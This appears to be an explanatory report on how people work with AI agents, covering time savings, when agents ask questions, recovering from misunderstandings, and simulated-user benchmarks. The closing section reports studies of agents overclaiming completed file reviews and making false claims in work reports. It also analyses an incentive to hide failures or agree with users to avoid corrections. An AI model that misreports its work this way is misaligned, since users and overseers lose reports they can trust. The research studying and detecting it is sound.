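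| Chen and Stratton's firm records | Coding productivity and the firm's output | Firms chose when to adopt |
| BCG's and Glean's surveys | How people experience the work | Self-reports; correlations; both companies sell AI services or products |
| Anthropic's company interviews | How firms reorganize | Only Claude customers; no measurement of time |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a person can finish each task faster, take on more tasks and end the day more tired. Only METR's trials measure net time directly, and the second trial probably understates the gain. Agents now likely save most programmers time, even after counting the time spent managing the agents, based on these trials and the records from Anthropic and the firms Chen and Stratton studied. For other occupations, the evidence is mostly people's own estimates.

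### When the net result is a gain

An average saving doesn't tell a user whether to hand over a particular job. A simple model helps with that. Suppose the job would take the user *A* minutes alone. Briefing the agent takes *b* minutes, and checking and correcting its work takes a fraction *k* of *A*. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails, the user does the whole job by hand. The user's average time with the agent is then

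*b* + *kA* + (1 − *p*)*A*.

This is less than *A* when

*p* > *k* + *b*/*A*.

The agent saves time on average if its chance of success is greater than the combined cost of checking and briefing, measured as a share of the time the job would take by hand. Some invented examples show how much the required success rate can vary:

| Job | Time alone | Briefing | Checking and correcting, as a share of time alone | Success rate needed |
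|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fix to a spreadsheet | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 10% | 70% |
| Rent chart | 60 minutes | 6 minutes | 20% | 30% |
| Program with good automated tests | 8 hours | 30 minutes | 10% | 16% |
| Memo whose every source needs reading | 8 hours | 30 minutes | 70% | 76% |

A short task is often not worth handing to an agent, because explaining it takes most of the time it would take to do. With a long task, explaining it takes a much smaller share of the time, but the agent has more chances to go wrong, so its success rate may fall.

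**Expertise.** In the 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, 15% of novices' sessions showed firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic used a model to rate expertise from the transcripts, based more on knowledge of the subject than on programming skill. An accountant who has never programmed could count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script has to enforce.

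These rates can't go straight into the formula, because many sessions without firm evidence of success still succeeded at least partly. Expertise can also reduce the time an agent saves, because an expert may be able to do the task quickly alone. That was probably part of the problem for the developers in METR's first trial. Users gain most when they know the subject well enough to brief the agent and check its work, but would be slow to do the work by hand. The housing researcher, for example, knows the rent data well but would need an hour to make the chart.

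If each agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of the user's attention, five agents fill the user's time, and a sixth would only add to the queue. The practical limit is lower because switching between agents takes effort and their tasks may depend on each other. Users can manage more agents when each job runs longer without needing help.

**Ease of checking.** Checking time matters most in long jobs, where briefing is a small part of the total. The program and the memo in the table take the same time to write and the same time to brief, but the memo needs a much higher success rate to save time because someone has to read every source to check it. If checking takes as long as doing the work by hand, the agent can't save time at any success rate.

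A user can also reduce *k* by checking less, but the formula assumes that she still notices every failure.

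## When an agent should ask and when it should go ahead

An agent that lacks a piece of information can ask the user or guess. Asking takes some of her attention now, but she may have to correct a wrong guess later. The housing researcher would gladly have answered a question about the American dates, but she would have been less pleased to approve the colour of every bar in the chart.

### The ask-or-proceed rule

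Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that scanned a user's email for meetings to put in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment added. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and filled in the appointment if it was high. A needless question is usually less annoying than an unwanted appointment, but someone who wants the appointment would rather not answer a question first.

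Horvitz found the cutoffs by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. For an agent that already has a task, doing nothing is not an option, so the comparison becomes simpler. Suppose a right guess costs nothing, a wrong guess costs *L* to undo, and a question costs *c* whatever the answer is. If the guess is wrong with probability *q*, going ahead costs *qL* on average. The agent should therefore ask when

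*qL* > *c*.

Here are two invented decisions from the rent project, assuming that a question takes two minutes of the researcher's time, including getting back to what she was doing:

| | Choosing the order of districts in the chart | Deleting the forty original files after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the guess is wrong | 30% | 2% |
| Cost of undoing it | 3 minutes | 300 minutes, to get the files from the offices again |
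| Average cost of going ahead | 0.9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Cost of asking | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Better choice | Go ahead | Ask |

Asking about the order would be worthwhile only if the agent's guess were wrong more than 67% of the time. That can't happen with two possible orders, because the likelier one is wrong at most half the time. For the deletion, a 0.7% chance of being wrong is enough to justify a question. If nobody else had copies of the files, no amount of work would restore them, so *L* would have to represent the harm of losing them.

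The agent has to estimate these numbers, and it can get them badly wrong. The agent that merged the rent files showed no sign of treating the date format as uncertain, and a rule about uncertainty doesn't help when the agent doesn't notice that it should be uncertain. *L* also depends on whether the user spots the mistake. She would see an odd order of districts at once, but she might publish swapped dates without noticing. *c* rises when she is concentrating on something else. LookOut waited before offering help, and waited longer after longer emails, because users wanted time to read them first.

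Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this kind of rule into a procedure for language models. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want. For each question it could ask, it calculates how much the answer would improve its final choice on average, and it asks the best question only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. It therefore doesn't ask a question whose answer wouldn't change its choice, even when it is very uncertain about what the user wants.

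In one test, identifying an animal correctly earned 1 point and identifying a disease correctly earned 10, while each question deducted the same number of points in both cases. The model kept asking about diseases for several rounds after a rule based only on its confidence would have stopped it. Across all the tasks, the procedure matched or beat the best simpler method in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had tuned the simpler methods. It did worse when the deduction per question was large. With 0.2 points deducted per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the guessing game with −0.96 points, when it could have scored 0 by asking nothing.

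### Least collaborative effort

People in conversation face the same tradeoff, and they rarely resolve it by spelling everything out. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied how pairs of people agree on what they are referring to and concluded that they try to minimize their joint effort. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this the principle of least collaborative effort. That effort is "the work that both do" from when one person starts a contribution until both accept it as understood.

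Speakers often fall short of the complete, clear sentences that the older principle of least effort requires, because they are short of time, make mistakes or don't know what the listener knows. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a speaker who is unsure of a name says "a man called Annegra?" and the listener replies, "Yeah, Allegra." This correction probably took less work than finding out the right name beforehand would have.

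A short brief can therefore be sensible. For the rent files, a short request followed by one good question from the agent would have taken less total effort than a long list of facts.

The principle needs some adjustment for agents because the effort is divided so unevenly. An agent can search forty files without taking up anyone's attention, but the user has to read whatever it writes to her. Apart from computing costs and delays, keeping the joint effort low mostly means keeping the user's effort low.

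Effort also depends on the medium. Face to face, a well-timed "okay" takes almost no effort, but people typing to each other can't time it precisely and may interrupt. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* says that in email and letters, people say more before they check that the other person has understood. A user who is watching an agent can answer quick questions as she would in a chat. If she has left it to work for an hour, the exchange is closer to email, and she will usually prefer one message with three questions to three separate messages.

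### Training models to ask better questions

One barrier Sharma and colleagues identified is that AI systems rarely ask what the user meant. Asking more questions doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to ask questions about incomplete bug reports. A simulated user answered from the full report, and a separate agent then tried to fix the bug. The table shows the results for 250 reports.

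| Who asked the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5, fixing the faults in three more reports while asking 41% fewer questions. The researchers had rewarded it for asking questions that were specific to the fault, not already answered in the report, answerable by a user and of a kind that tended to matter for the repair. Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate was only 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Users can usually share an error message or a version number, but few know the order in which a program's internal components run.

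CLARITI also asked about the error itself in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. Information about the error was the kind most strongly associated with success. However, a judging model rated only about 37% of each model's questions as answerable.

*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) reports a similar result for coding models trained under a limit on questions. The models asked less often, got more problems right, and saved a larger share of their questions for the harder problems.

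### Putting a price on the user's attention

Counting questions treats a quick, necessary question the same as a long one about something the user has already explained. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, therefore gave each question a cost of

1 + *e* + *w*,

where *e* is the effort of reading it and *w* is how avoidable it was, both from 0 to 1. A judging model scored *w* as low only if the answer was missing from the conversation, the agent couldn't look it up, the task needed it and the user could supply it. A short, necessary question might cost 1.2 units, and a rambling one about something the user had already said might cost 2.6.

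To check whether the cost score matched people's impressions, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time. The avoidability score alone predicted their judgments almost as well, while question length predicted little. Needless questions seem to bother people more than long ones do, although the annotators only read the questions and didn't have to answer them.

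Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. With no limit on questions, the models scored an average of 49.4 out of 100, about 14 points more than when they couldn't ask at all. Limits on the number of questions had these effects:

| Limit | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
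| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The models kept 86% to 94% of their total score under these limits, but they earned most of that score without asking anything, so the percentages understate how much the limits reduced the benefit of asking. A limit of one question removed half of that benefit. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much the user values her attention. Questions beyond the third earned about 1.8 points per unit of attention, so a limit of three suits a user who values a unit of her attention at more than that.

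The models also differed greatly in how well they asked questions. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Telling models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16%. Having a model check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced it by another 13% beyond the effect of the limits, with little loss in score.

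These results depend on the behavior of the simulated users, who were told to reveal details only when asked. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the checking method raised the score by 11.7 points for these users but lowered it by 2.5 points for users who followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Real users probably differ from one another at least as much as these two simulated groups do.

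### Asking about the goal first

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 84 tasks and gave it to the agents at set points during the work. They counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, almost as often as agents that had known it from the start (80%). Agents that learned it 30% of the way through succeeded 50% of the time. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal was no better than never learning it.

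Information about inputs, such as which data to use, lost its value more slowly, perhaps because agents could find some of it themselves. But agents that received it 90% of the way through succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% for those that never received it. A late answer may force an agent to redo work it has nearly finished. Some of these percentages come from very few tasks, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

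Agents that could choose when to ask did so late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required nine models to ask all their questions before writing any code. The 100 tasks came from freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000, and another model played the client. GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks, 67. Models that could explain the client's requirements more accurately after the questions also tended to complete more tasks, though a stronger model may be better at both.

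Questions at the start can't cover limits that the agent doesn't know exist. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates what agents would gain from the information they ask for, and finds that it would mainly help them complete tasks and do little to stop them from violating constraints. The column names in the rent files were a limit of this kind. The agent thought it was tidying up, so it had no reason to ask about them.

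### Options between asking and guessing

An agent that lacks information doesn't have to choose between interrupting the user and silently guessing. It has several other options:

| Option | When it works well | Example from the rent files | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look the answer up | The answer is on record | Compare the dates with the months in the file names | The search fails, or the record doesn't show what the user wants |
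| State the assumption and proceed | A mistake is cheap to undo | "I read every date as day first" | The user overlooks it |
| Do the reversible part first | Some work doesn't depend on the answer, or is easy to undo | Merge copies and leave the originals alone | The answer changes work already done |
| Collect questions into one message | The user is away and nothing is urgent | Ask about dates and utilities together | The agent builds on a wrong guess in the meantime |

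Looking things up works well for mundane articulation, such as the date convention, but an agent can't assume that recorded facts show what the user prefers. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, the checking method sometimes blocked useful questions because it treated options listed on a product page as the shopper's choices.

An agent should sometimes ask before it searches. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an agent that can search, ask or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with nothing else to do should often search first, because waiting for a reply wastes its time. An agent with other work can do better by asking at once, since the user may answer while it works. It can still search if no reply comes, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

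In one of their examples, a search has a 50% chance of finding the answer and the user is available half the time. The agent without other work searches first and needs the user's answer in 50% of cases. The agent with other work asks immediately and gets the user's answer in 75% of cases. If the second agent couldn't withdraw its question, searching first would be better for it. It would then interrupt the user less often but do slightly worse overall than when it can withdraw the question, so asking less isn't always better.

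With several agents, the order in which the user answers matters too. Suppose one agent has an urgent question that it could probably answer by searching, and another has a less urgent question that it probably couldn't. With only these two, the user may do best to answer the urgent question first. If a third agent has a question that only she can answer, it can be better to start with the less urgent one, because the first agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free for the third. No fixed priority for each question can produce both orders. In 864 artificial cases, a policy that took such effects into account incurred penalties 18% to 31% lower on average than three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes, however, that the agents know how likely their searches are to succeed and that every answer is correct.

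Stating an assumption is often the option that takes the user the least effort, because she only has to respond if the assumption is wrong. But she has to see it. "I left out 42 rows with blank cells" at the top of a short message would probably have led the researcher to Eastgate, but it might not have in the fourth paragraph of a report.

Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a system is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an agent unsure about the American dates could merge the other twenty files and hold back the American ones until it has more information.

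An agent can interrupt less often by saving its questions and asking them together, but only if the questions can wait. Gulati and colleagues' results suggest that an agent should ask about the goal almost immediately, even if it expects to have other questions later.

### The Human Tool proposal

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes reversing the usual arrangement, in which a person runs the job and calls on AI when they need it. The agent divides up and tracks the work, calling on the person only where needed, much as it would call a search tool. It has a profile of what the person can do, what they know or prefer, and which decisions need their approval, and at each step it checks whether the work requires any of these.

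The researchers tested the idea with 32 people. Half planned trips and half wrote story outlines. Everyone did one 15-minute task with the Human Tool system and another with an ordinary chat assistant, both based on GPT-4o. With Human Tool, accuracy in travel planning was 86.7%, compared with 72.7% for the ordinary assistant. Story quality, as scored by a model, was 68.4 compared with 58.6, and human raters also preferred the Human Tool stories. Participants reported about 20% less mental effort with Human Tool in story writing, but the reduction in travel planning wasn't statistically significant. One participant described the "management burden" of the ordinary assistant.

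This is direct evidence that an agent can take over some of the coordination and leave people with less to manage. But some of the improvement may have come from better briefing rather than from calling on people selectively, because the Human Tool system also gave step-by-step guidance and encouragement and drew on profiles that participants had filled in beforehand. GPT-4o is also an old model, and 15 minutes is too short to show what happens when a plan goes wrong on the second day.

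### Losing control of the plan

An agent that decides when to ask also chooses which decisions to make without the user. The user sees one choice at a time, usually between options the agent has selected, and may never learn that the job could have been set up differently. Some participants in the experiment said they felt "carried along", and Tang and colleagues suggest adding brief checkpoints to give users more control.

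They also argue that "tool" describes only how the work is coordinated, and that people's judgement of usefulness and quality still decides whether the result is good. That addresses the worry about whose interests the system serves, but not the one about control. A traveller can be satisfied with an itinerary she had little say in. She may also struggle to explain a plan she never saw as a whole if something goes wrong with work she is answerable for.

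The objection is strongest for the goal and the overall plan, and weaker for the order of steps or keeping track of what is finished. The user could reasonably approve a short plan at the start and leave the coordination to the agent. Reviewing the plan takes some attention, but it happens when an answer about the goal is most useful. People do seem to use the opportunity, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. Horvitz also wanted users to be able to stop an automated service easily, which would let the researcher intervene later without supervising every step.

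A plan for merging the rent files would fit in three lines, and she could read it in less time than either of her corrections took. But it would have let her stop the agent from changing the column names only if it had listed that change.

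## How an agent can bring a session back to the task

Currently, users mostly have to bring a session back to the task themselves. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that in the coding sessions Tang, Chen and colleagues studied, most breakdowns that were visibly resolved needed an explicit correction from the user. An agent could take over some of this work by replying differently when the user objects.

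### The Eastgate exchange with a better reply

The housing researcher's fourth message about her chart was "Eastgate is gone again. Why do you keep doing this?" The agent apologized, and the two of them discussed its conduct until her seventh message. Suppose the agent had instead opened its script, found the fault and fixed it before writing back:

> Eastgate disappeared because my script deleted every row with a blank cell. I also called the last chart complete without opening it. I removed the deletion step and replaced the old chart with a new one. It shows all 12 districts in your table, and Eastgate's median uses all 42 of its rows. You asked for median rents by district with the axis starting at zero, and nothing else is left to do.

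| Change | What it removes |
|---|---|
| One sentence names the error and its cause | The long apology, the untestable reason about layout and the questions that followed |
| The agent corrects the script | The repair by hand, which the next run undid |
| The reply includes a check she can repeat | "Did you even look at it?" and some of her own checking |
| The reply restates the goal and what is still open | "Where were we?" |
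| The agent takes the next step | A message telling it to carry on |

In the invented figures for this session, she spent 40 minutes, 23 of them from the fourth message onwards. If the better reply had taken eight minutes of her time, as the repair that finally worked did, the session would have taken 25 minutes. The second stall would have lasted one turn instead of five. Looking for the cause after her second message would have helped even more, because Eastgate would not have disappeared again.

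The agent has to find the cause before it writes the first sentence, since a plausible guess could start the same discussion. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case much like Eastgate. A user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added some code and wrote that the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the user objected, and found that the routine threw away every database command because each one began with a comment.

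None of the studies below compares a reply like this with an ordinary one, so the full reply is only a proposal. The evidence for five related behaviours varies:

| Behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Keeping a visible record of the goal and open items | Proposed |
| Finding the wrong assumption and discarding only what rests on it | Tested in guessing games and simulated bookings |
| Restarting with a handover note | Proposed; researchers have tested restarting without a note |
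| Saving a recurring complaint as a standing instruction | Tested for success and cost, but not for fewer complaints |
| Coordinating through the shared document | Tested with 20 people |

### Keeping track of what is still open

A visible record can be a few lines in a file or beside the conversation, listing what the user wants, what is finished and what isn't. For the rent chart, "Eastgate missing" would have stayed on the list, even after an apology, until the agent had seen Eastgate in the image.

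Agents can lose track of requirements. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) examined 287 failed runs in which a simulated user had revealed the requirements of a programming task bit by bit. About a third of the failure labels were for a requirement that the user had stated but the agent never implemented. The researchers had told the agents to save a plan at the start, so an early plan doesn't prevent forgetting. The agent would have to update the plan whenever the user adds a requirement. The experiment didn't test this, so it gives a reason to try updating the plan but doesn't show that doing so works.

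When a user makes the same complaint across sessions, the agent can save a standing instruction. The instruction should state the specific fix, such as "Keep rows with blank cells", because "stop losing districts" would leave the agent to guess how to keep them.

### Finding the assumption that went wrong

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method for finding the misunderstanding behind a failed conversation. In an example adapted from the paper, a traveller tells a booking assistant that she can't leave before 6 p.m., but the assistant notes that she must leave before 6 p.m. It correctly notes that she wants a direct flight and will pay up to $300. It offers the only flight that fits all three notes, and she rejects it. Her rejection shows that at least one note is wrong, but not which one.

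Loci considers each remaining flight and works out which notes would have to be wrong if that were the flight she wanted. Suppose each note has a 90% chance of being right. A flight's weight is then the product of 0.9 for every note it fits and 0.1 for every note it breaks. (The full method can also treat some misreadings as likelier than others.)

| Remaining flight | Notes it breaks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
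| Evening, direct, $250 | Departure | 0.081 |
| Evening, direct, $280 | Departure | 0.081 |
| Morning, one stop, $200 | Direct | 0.081 |
| Evening, one stop, $400 | All three | 0.001 |

The probability that note *i* is wrong is

*c*ᵢ = (total weight of the flights that break note *i*)/(total weight of all remaining flights).

This probability is 0.163/0.244, or about 67%, for the departure note, about 34% for the direct-flight note, and about 0.4% for the price note. The probabilities can add up to more than 100% because several notes may be wrong at once.

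Loci then takes the most suspicious note and compares its probability with two thresholds. If the probability is below the lower threshold, the assistant keeps the note. If it is above the higher one, the assistant drops the note without asking. If it is between the two, the assistant asks the user to confirm the note. It repeats this for the other notes before resuming the task.

The researchers tested Loci mainly on Twenty Questions, in which an assistant tries to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions. In one version, they inserted misreadings. In another, the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own questions and made its own mistakes. The table shows how many more questions, checks and wrong guesses the assistant needed on average after its first failure.

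| What the assistant did | Inserted mistakes | Its own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted from scratch | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| Checked its notes, latest first | 13.8 | 20.2 |
| Used Loci and always checked the suspicious note | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Used Loci and always dropped the suspicious note | 30.2 | 11.1 |
| Used Loci to choose between keeping, checking and dropping | 10.0 | 8.1 |

Restarting was inefficient because the assistant threw away everything it had understood correctly. Restarting worked much better in simulated service dialogues, such as hotel searches, where the assistant could recover a lost fact with a single question. In those dialogues, restarting took 3.17 further interactions, Loci took 2.63, and always dropping the suspicious note took even fewer. How much an agent should discard therefore depends on how hard the information is to recover.

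Llama was also poor at finding its own mistakes. When Loci chose which notes to check, recovery took 41.1% fewer interactions than when Llama chose. Morosini and colleagues suggest that whatever caused the misreading may also distort the diagnosis, which would be a good reason to have a separate program make the diagnosis. But Llama 3.1 8B is a weak model by today's standards, and a current agent might do better.

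Loci needs a complete list of what the user might want, and it assumes she doesn't change her mind. Nobody could write such a list for a rent chart. An agent can still use the same general approach by listing the assumptions behind the chart, looking for one that would make Eastgate disappear, and redoing only the steps that depend on it. Here it would recompute the medians, which depend on the deleted rows, and keep the axis and the colours.

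A handover note is a compromise between continuing and restarting. Before the user opens a new session, the agent could write down the goal, the facts she has confirmed, the finished files and how it checked them, the open items and the failed attempts. In the guessing games, a restarted assistant kept only the information that its rejected guess was wrong, so the results show how much harm losing everything can do but don't measure how much a note would help. A note can also carry the mistake into the new session. If it lists "removed incomplete rows" as finished work, the next agent will probably leave Eastgate out too, so the note should mark that step as the first agent's own choice.

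### Working in the document instead of the chat

Users can also make misunderstandings less likely by pointing to the work itself. *DocuTeam* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which several agents discuss a document while the user writes it. The user can drag agents onto a paragraph to start a discussion about it. The agents also watch for edits and start their own discussions, which appear beside the relevant text. The user can drag an idea she likes into the document, and the system adapts it to the surrounding text.

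Twenty people each improved two event plans, spending 30 minutes on each. They used DocuTeam for one plan and a side panel for the other. In the side panel, they had to start and steer all the discussions. Both versions generated the discussions in the same way.

| Average result | Side panel | DocuTeam |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to steer the agents | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Words added or changed in the plan | 323 | 449 |
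| Ideas from the agents used in the plan | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| Specificity of the plan (1–5) | 2.28 | 3.25 |
| Relevance of the plan (1–5) | 2.78 | 3.30 |
| Novelty of the plan (1–5) | 2.68 | 3.20 |
| Workability of the plan (1–5) | 3.28 | 3.40 (not significant) |
| Workload reported by the user | 4.26 | 4.65 (not significant) |

Two experienced event planners rated the plans without knowing which system people had used. The gain in specificity is fairly convincing, but the gains in relevance and novelty barely reached statistical significance. Participants were no more confident in the better plans, partly because the agents kept raising objections.

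DocuTeam cut steering messages by 46% but didn't make the work feel easier. One participant no longer had to think about how to steer the conversation after placing an agent on a paragraph, but another felt overwhelmed by information arriving from several places. Users seem to have swapped some writing to the agents for reading what the agents wrote. The agents remembered users' preferences in both versions, but only DocuTeam tied discussions to the document and let agents start them. The experiment can't show which of those two changes helped more.

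The housing researcher could similarly comment on the empty space in her chart where Eastgate should be. The comment would show the agent which chart she meant and what was wrong with it, and it would stay open until someone resolved it.

### Testing agents with simulated users

Researchers can't easily ask hundreds of people to repeat the same session with different agents, so they use programs that play the user, called user simulators. *SWE-Together*, *SWE-INTERACT* and *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) each present a programming benchmark that does this.

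| | SWE-Together | SWE-INTERACT | UserSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 109, rebuilt from recorded sessions | 75, adapted from existing benchmarks | 72, from project histories and existing benchmarks |
| Simulated user | Raises the original user's points when the agent's progress calls for them | Inspects the agent's files and reveals requirements gradually | Changes from turn to turn in how clear and how correct its messages are |
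| What it counts | Correctness and, separately, corrections | Whether the final code meets the original task's requirements | Whether the code passes, with a lower score for each extra turn |
| Main finding | Better agents needed fewer corrections | The best models succeeded about half as often as with complete instructions | The ranking depended on how many turns the agents had |

After each agent turn, the simulator in SWE-Together either stays silent, which is its default, or sends one message that may ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell the agent to inspect something. Among seven models, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded most often, in 63% of runs, and needed the fewest corrections, 1.38 per run. MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% of runs and needed 2.17 corrections per run. Across all seven, models that succeeded more often tended to need fewer corrections (correlation −0.92).

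Four people who compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. But unlike real users, the simulator can't interrupt an agent mid-turn or edit a file.

SWE-INTERACT uses a more active simulated user, an agent that can search the code and read the changes, and that behaves like the "expert nitpicker" from SWE-chat. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had the full instructions from the start and 26.7% when this user revealed them. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. The simulator accounts for some of this drop, because about 12% of the failure labels were for requirements it never mentioned. Scores also depend partly on the kind of user the testers chose, since replacing the nitpicker with a more cooperative user roughly halved the number of exchanges and raised success for four of the five models.

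UserSWE tests agents with a simulated user whose behavior changes during a session. The user may describe a problem clearly or vaguely, and may suggest no cause, the right cause, one that is slightly off or the wrong one. The researchers based these changes on 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. Only 19% of the sessions in which code changed opened with a clear description and a correct idea of the cause, and under 1% stayed that way for five turns. Three of four agents scored worse with the changing user than with one who was always clear and correct.

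UserSWE runs tests after every turn. If an agent solves a task after *k* turns out of a possible *K*, its score is

(*K* + 1 − *k*)/*K*,

and it gets zero if it never solves the task. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half a turn. With a limit of five turns, an agent that guesses wrong and then fixes the code has used two turns and scores 0.8. An agent that asks one good question and then gets the code right has used one and a half and scores 0.9.

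Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in one turn (31.9%). GPT-6 Astra solved the most within eight turns (81.9%), but it would have ranked near the bottom if the test had stopped after the first reply. Claude Opus 5 earned the highest average score because it had a high success rate and used fewer turns.

None of the three benchmarks separately counts talk about the agent's conduct. But researchers could test a visible list of open items fairly directly by running the same agent on SWE-INTERACT with and without the list and comparing how many requirements it forgets.

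### Training on whole conversations

Developers commonly train models by rewarding the next reply, which favours an immediate answer even when a question would lead to a better result. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rewarded a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. For each possible reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation several times. The reward is the average score of those conversations, and each one's score is

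task success − min(*λT*, 1) + *J*.

*T* is the number of tokens in the conversation, *λ* sets the penalty for length, and *J* is another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1. This formula can give a question a high reward if it prevents two rounds of correction.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in this way. With simulated users, it did 18.5% better on the tasks and used 13.3% fewer tokens than the best untrained alternative. They then had 201 people write documents with different assistants. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. These are early results from a model far weaker than today's agents.

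The simulated user matters a great deal. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small model with different simulators, rewarding each whole conversation. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. For another, they had trained a model on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. In a writing study, 283 people compared pairs of the resulting assistants:

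| Comparison | Share of choices won by the assistant named first |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-player, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% |
| Trained with the realistic simulator, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% |
| Trained with the realistic simulator, against the one trained with the role-player | 57.3% |

During training, the assistant's score had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with its own role-playing model as the user, but people noticed no improvement. The assistant had apparently learned to deal with an unusually cooperative and predictable user. A larger role-playing model didn't solve the problem, but a larger realistic simulator produced a better assistant.

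CollabLLM also used a role-player, but found benefits for real users. Suh and colleagues followed its procedure for their human study but used different models and rewards, so it isn't clear why the results disagree. In a separate benchmark, even the realistic simulator brought no significant improvement on coding or mathematics tasks. Neither study trained an agent that works with files and tools for an hour.

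Newer methods get more feedback from the simulated user. *MIMESIS* (2026) turns the simulator's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. Nam and colleagues suggest another kind of training, in which developers plant mistakes in the conversation and reward the model for reaching the right answer anyway. An agent needs to do something similar after its own mistake.

### When fewer corrections are a bad sign

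In SWE-Together, agents that needed fewer corrections usually did better work. This could stop being true if developers rewarded agents for avoiding corrections, because an agent can also avoid them by hiding its failures or agreeing with whatever the user says.

A simplified calculation shows the incentive to hide. Suppose training subtracts one point for each correction. If the agent admits a failure, the user corrects it and it loses one point. If it hides the failure, it loses the point only when the user notices, which happens with probability *d*. Hiding therefore costs less on average unless users notice everything. Now suppose auditors check a share *a* of the cases users missed and subtract *h* points for each failure they find. Hiding then costs

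*d* + (1 − *d*)*ah*

on average, which is more than one point only if *ah* is greater than 1. If the auditors check one case in ten, they have to subtract more than ten points for a hidden failure. Developers could also stop subtracting points for corrections that follow the agent's own admission.

Agents leave out a lot even in tests that offer no such reward. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't read every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. A user who trusted such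 a report wouldn't have known that the agent needed correcting.

Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from ordinary coding sessions against the agents' logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. They also built a detector that compares a report with the log. It scored 93.1 out of 100, about 13 points better than just asking the same model to look for false or unsupported claims. Developers could run a check like this on every report, though an agent trained against one detector might learn to write claims that the detector misses.

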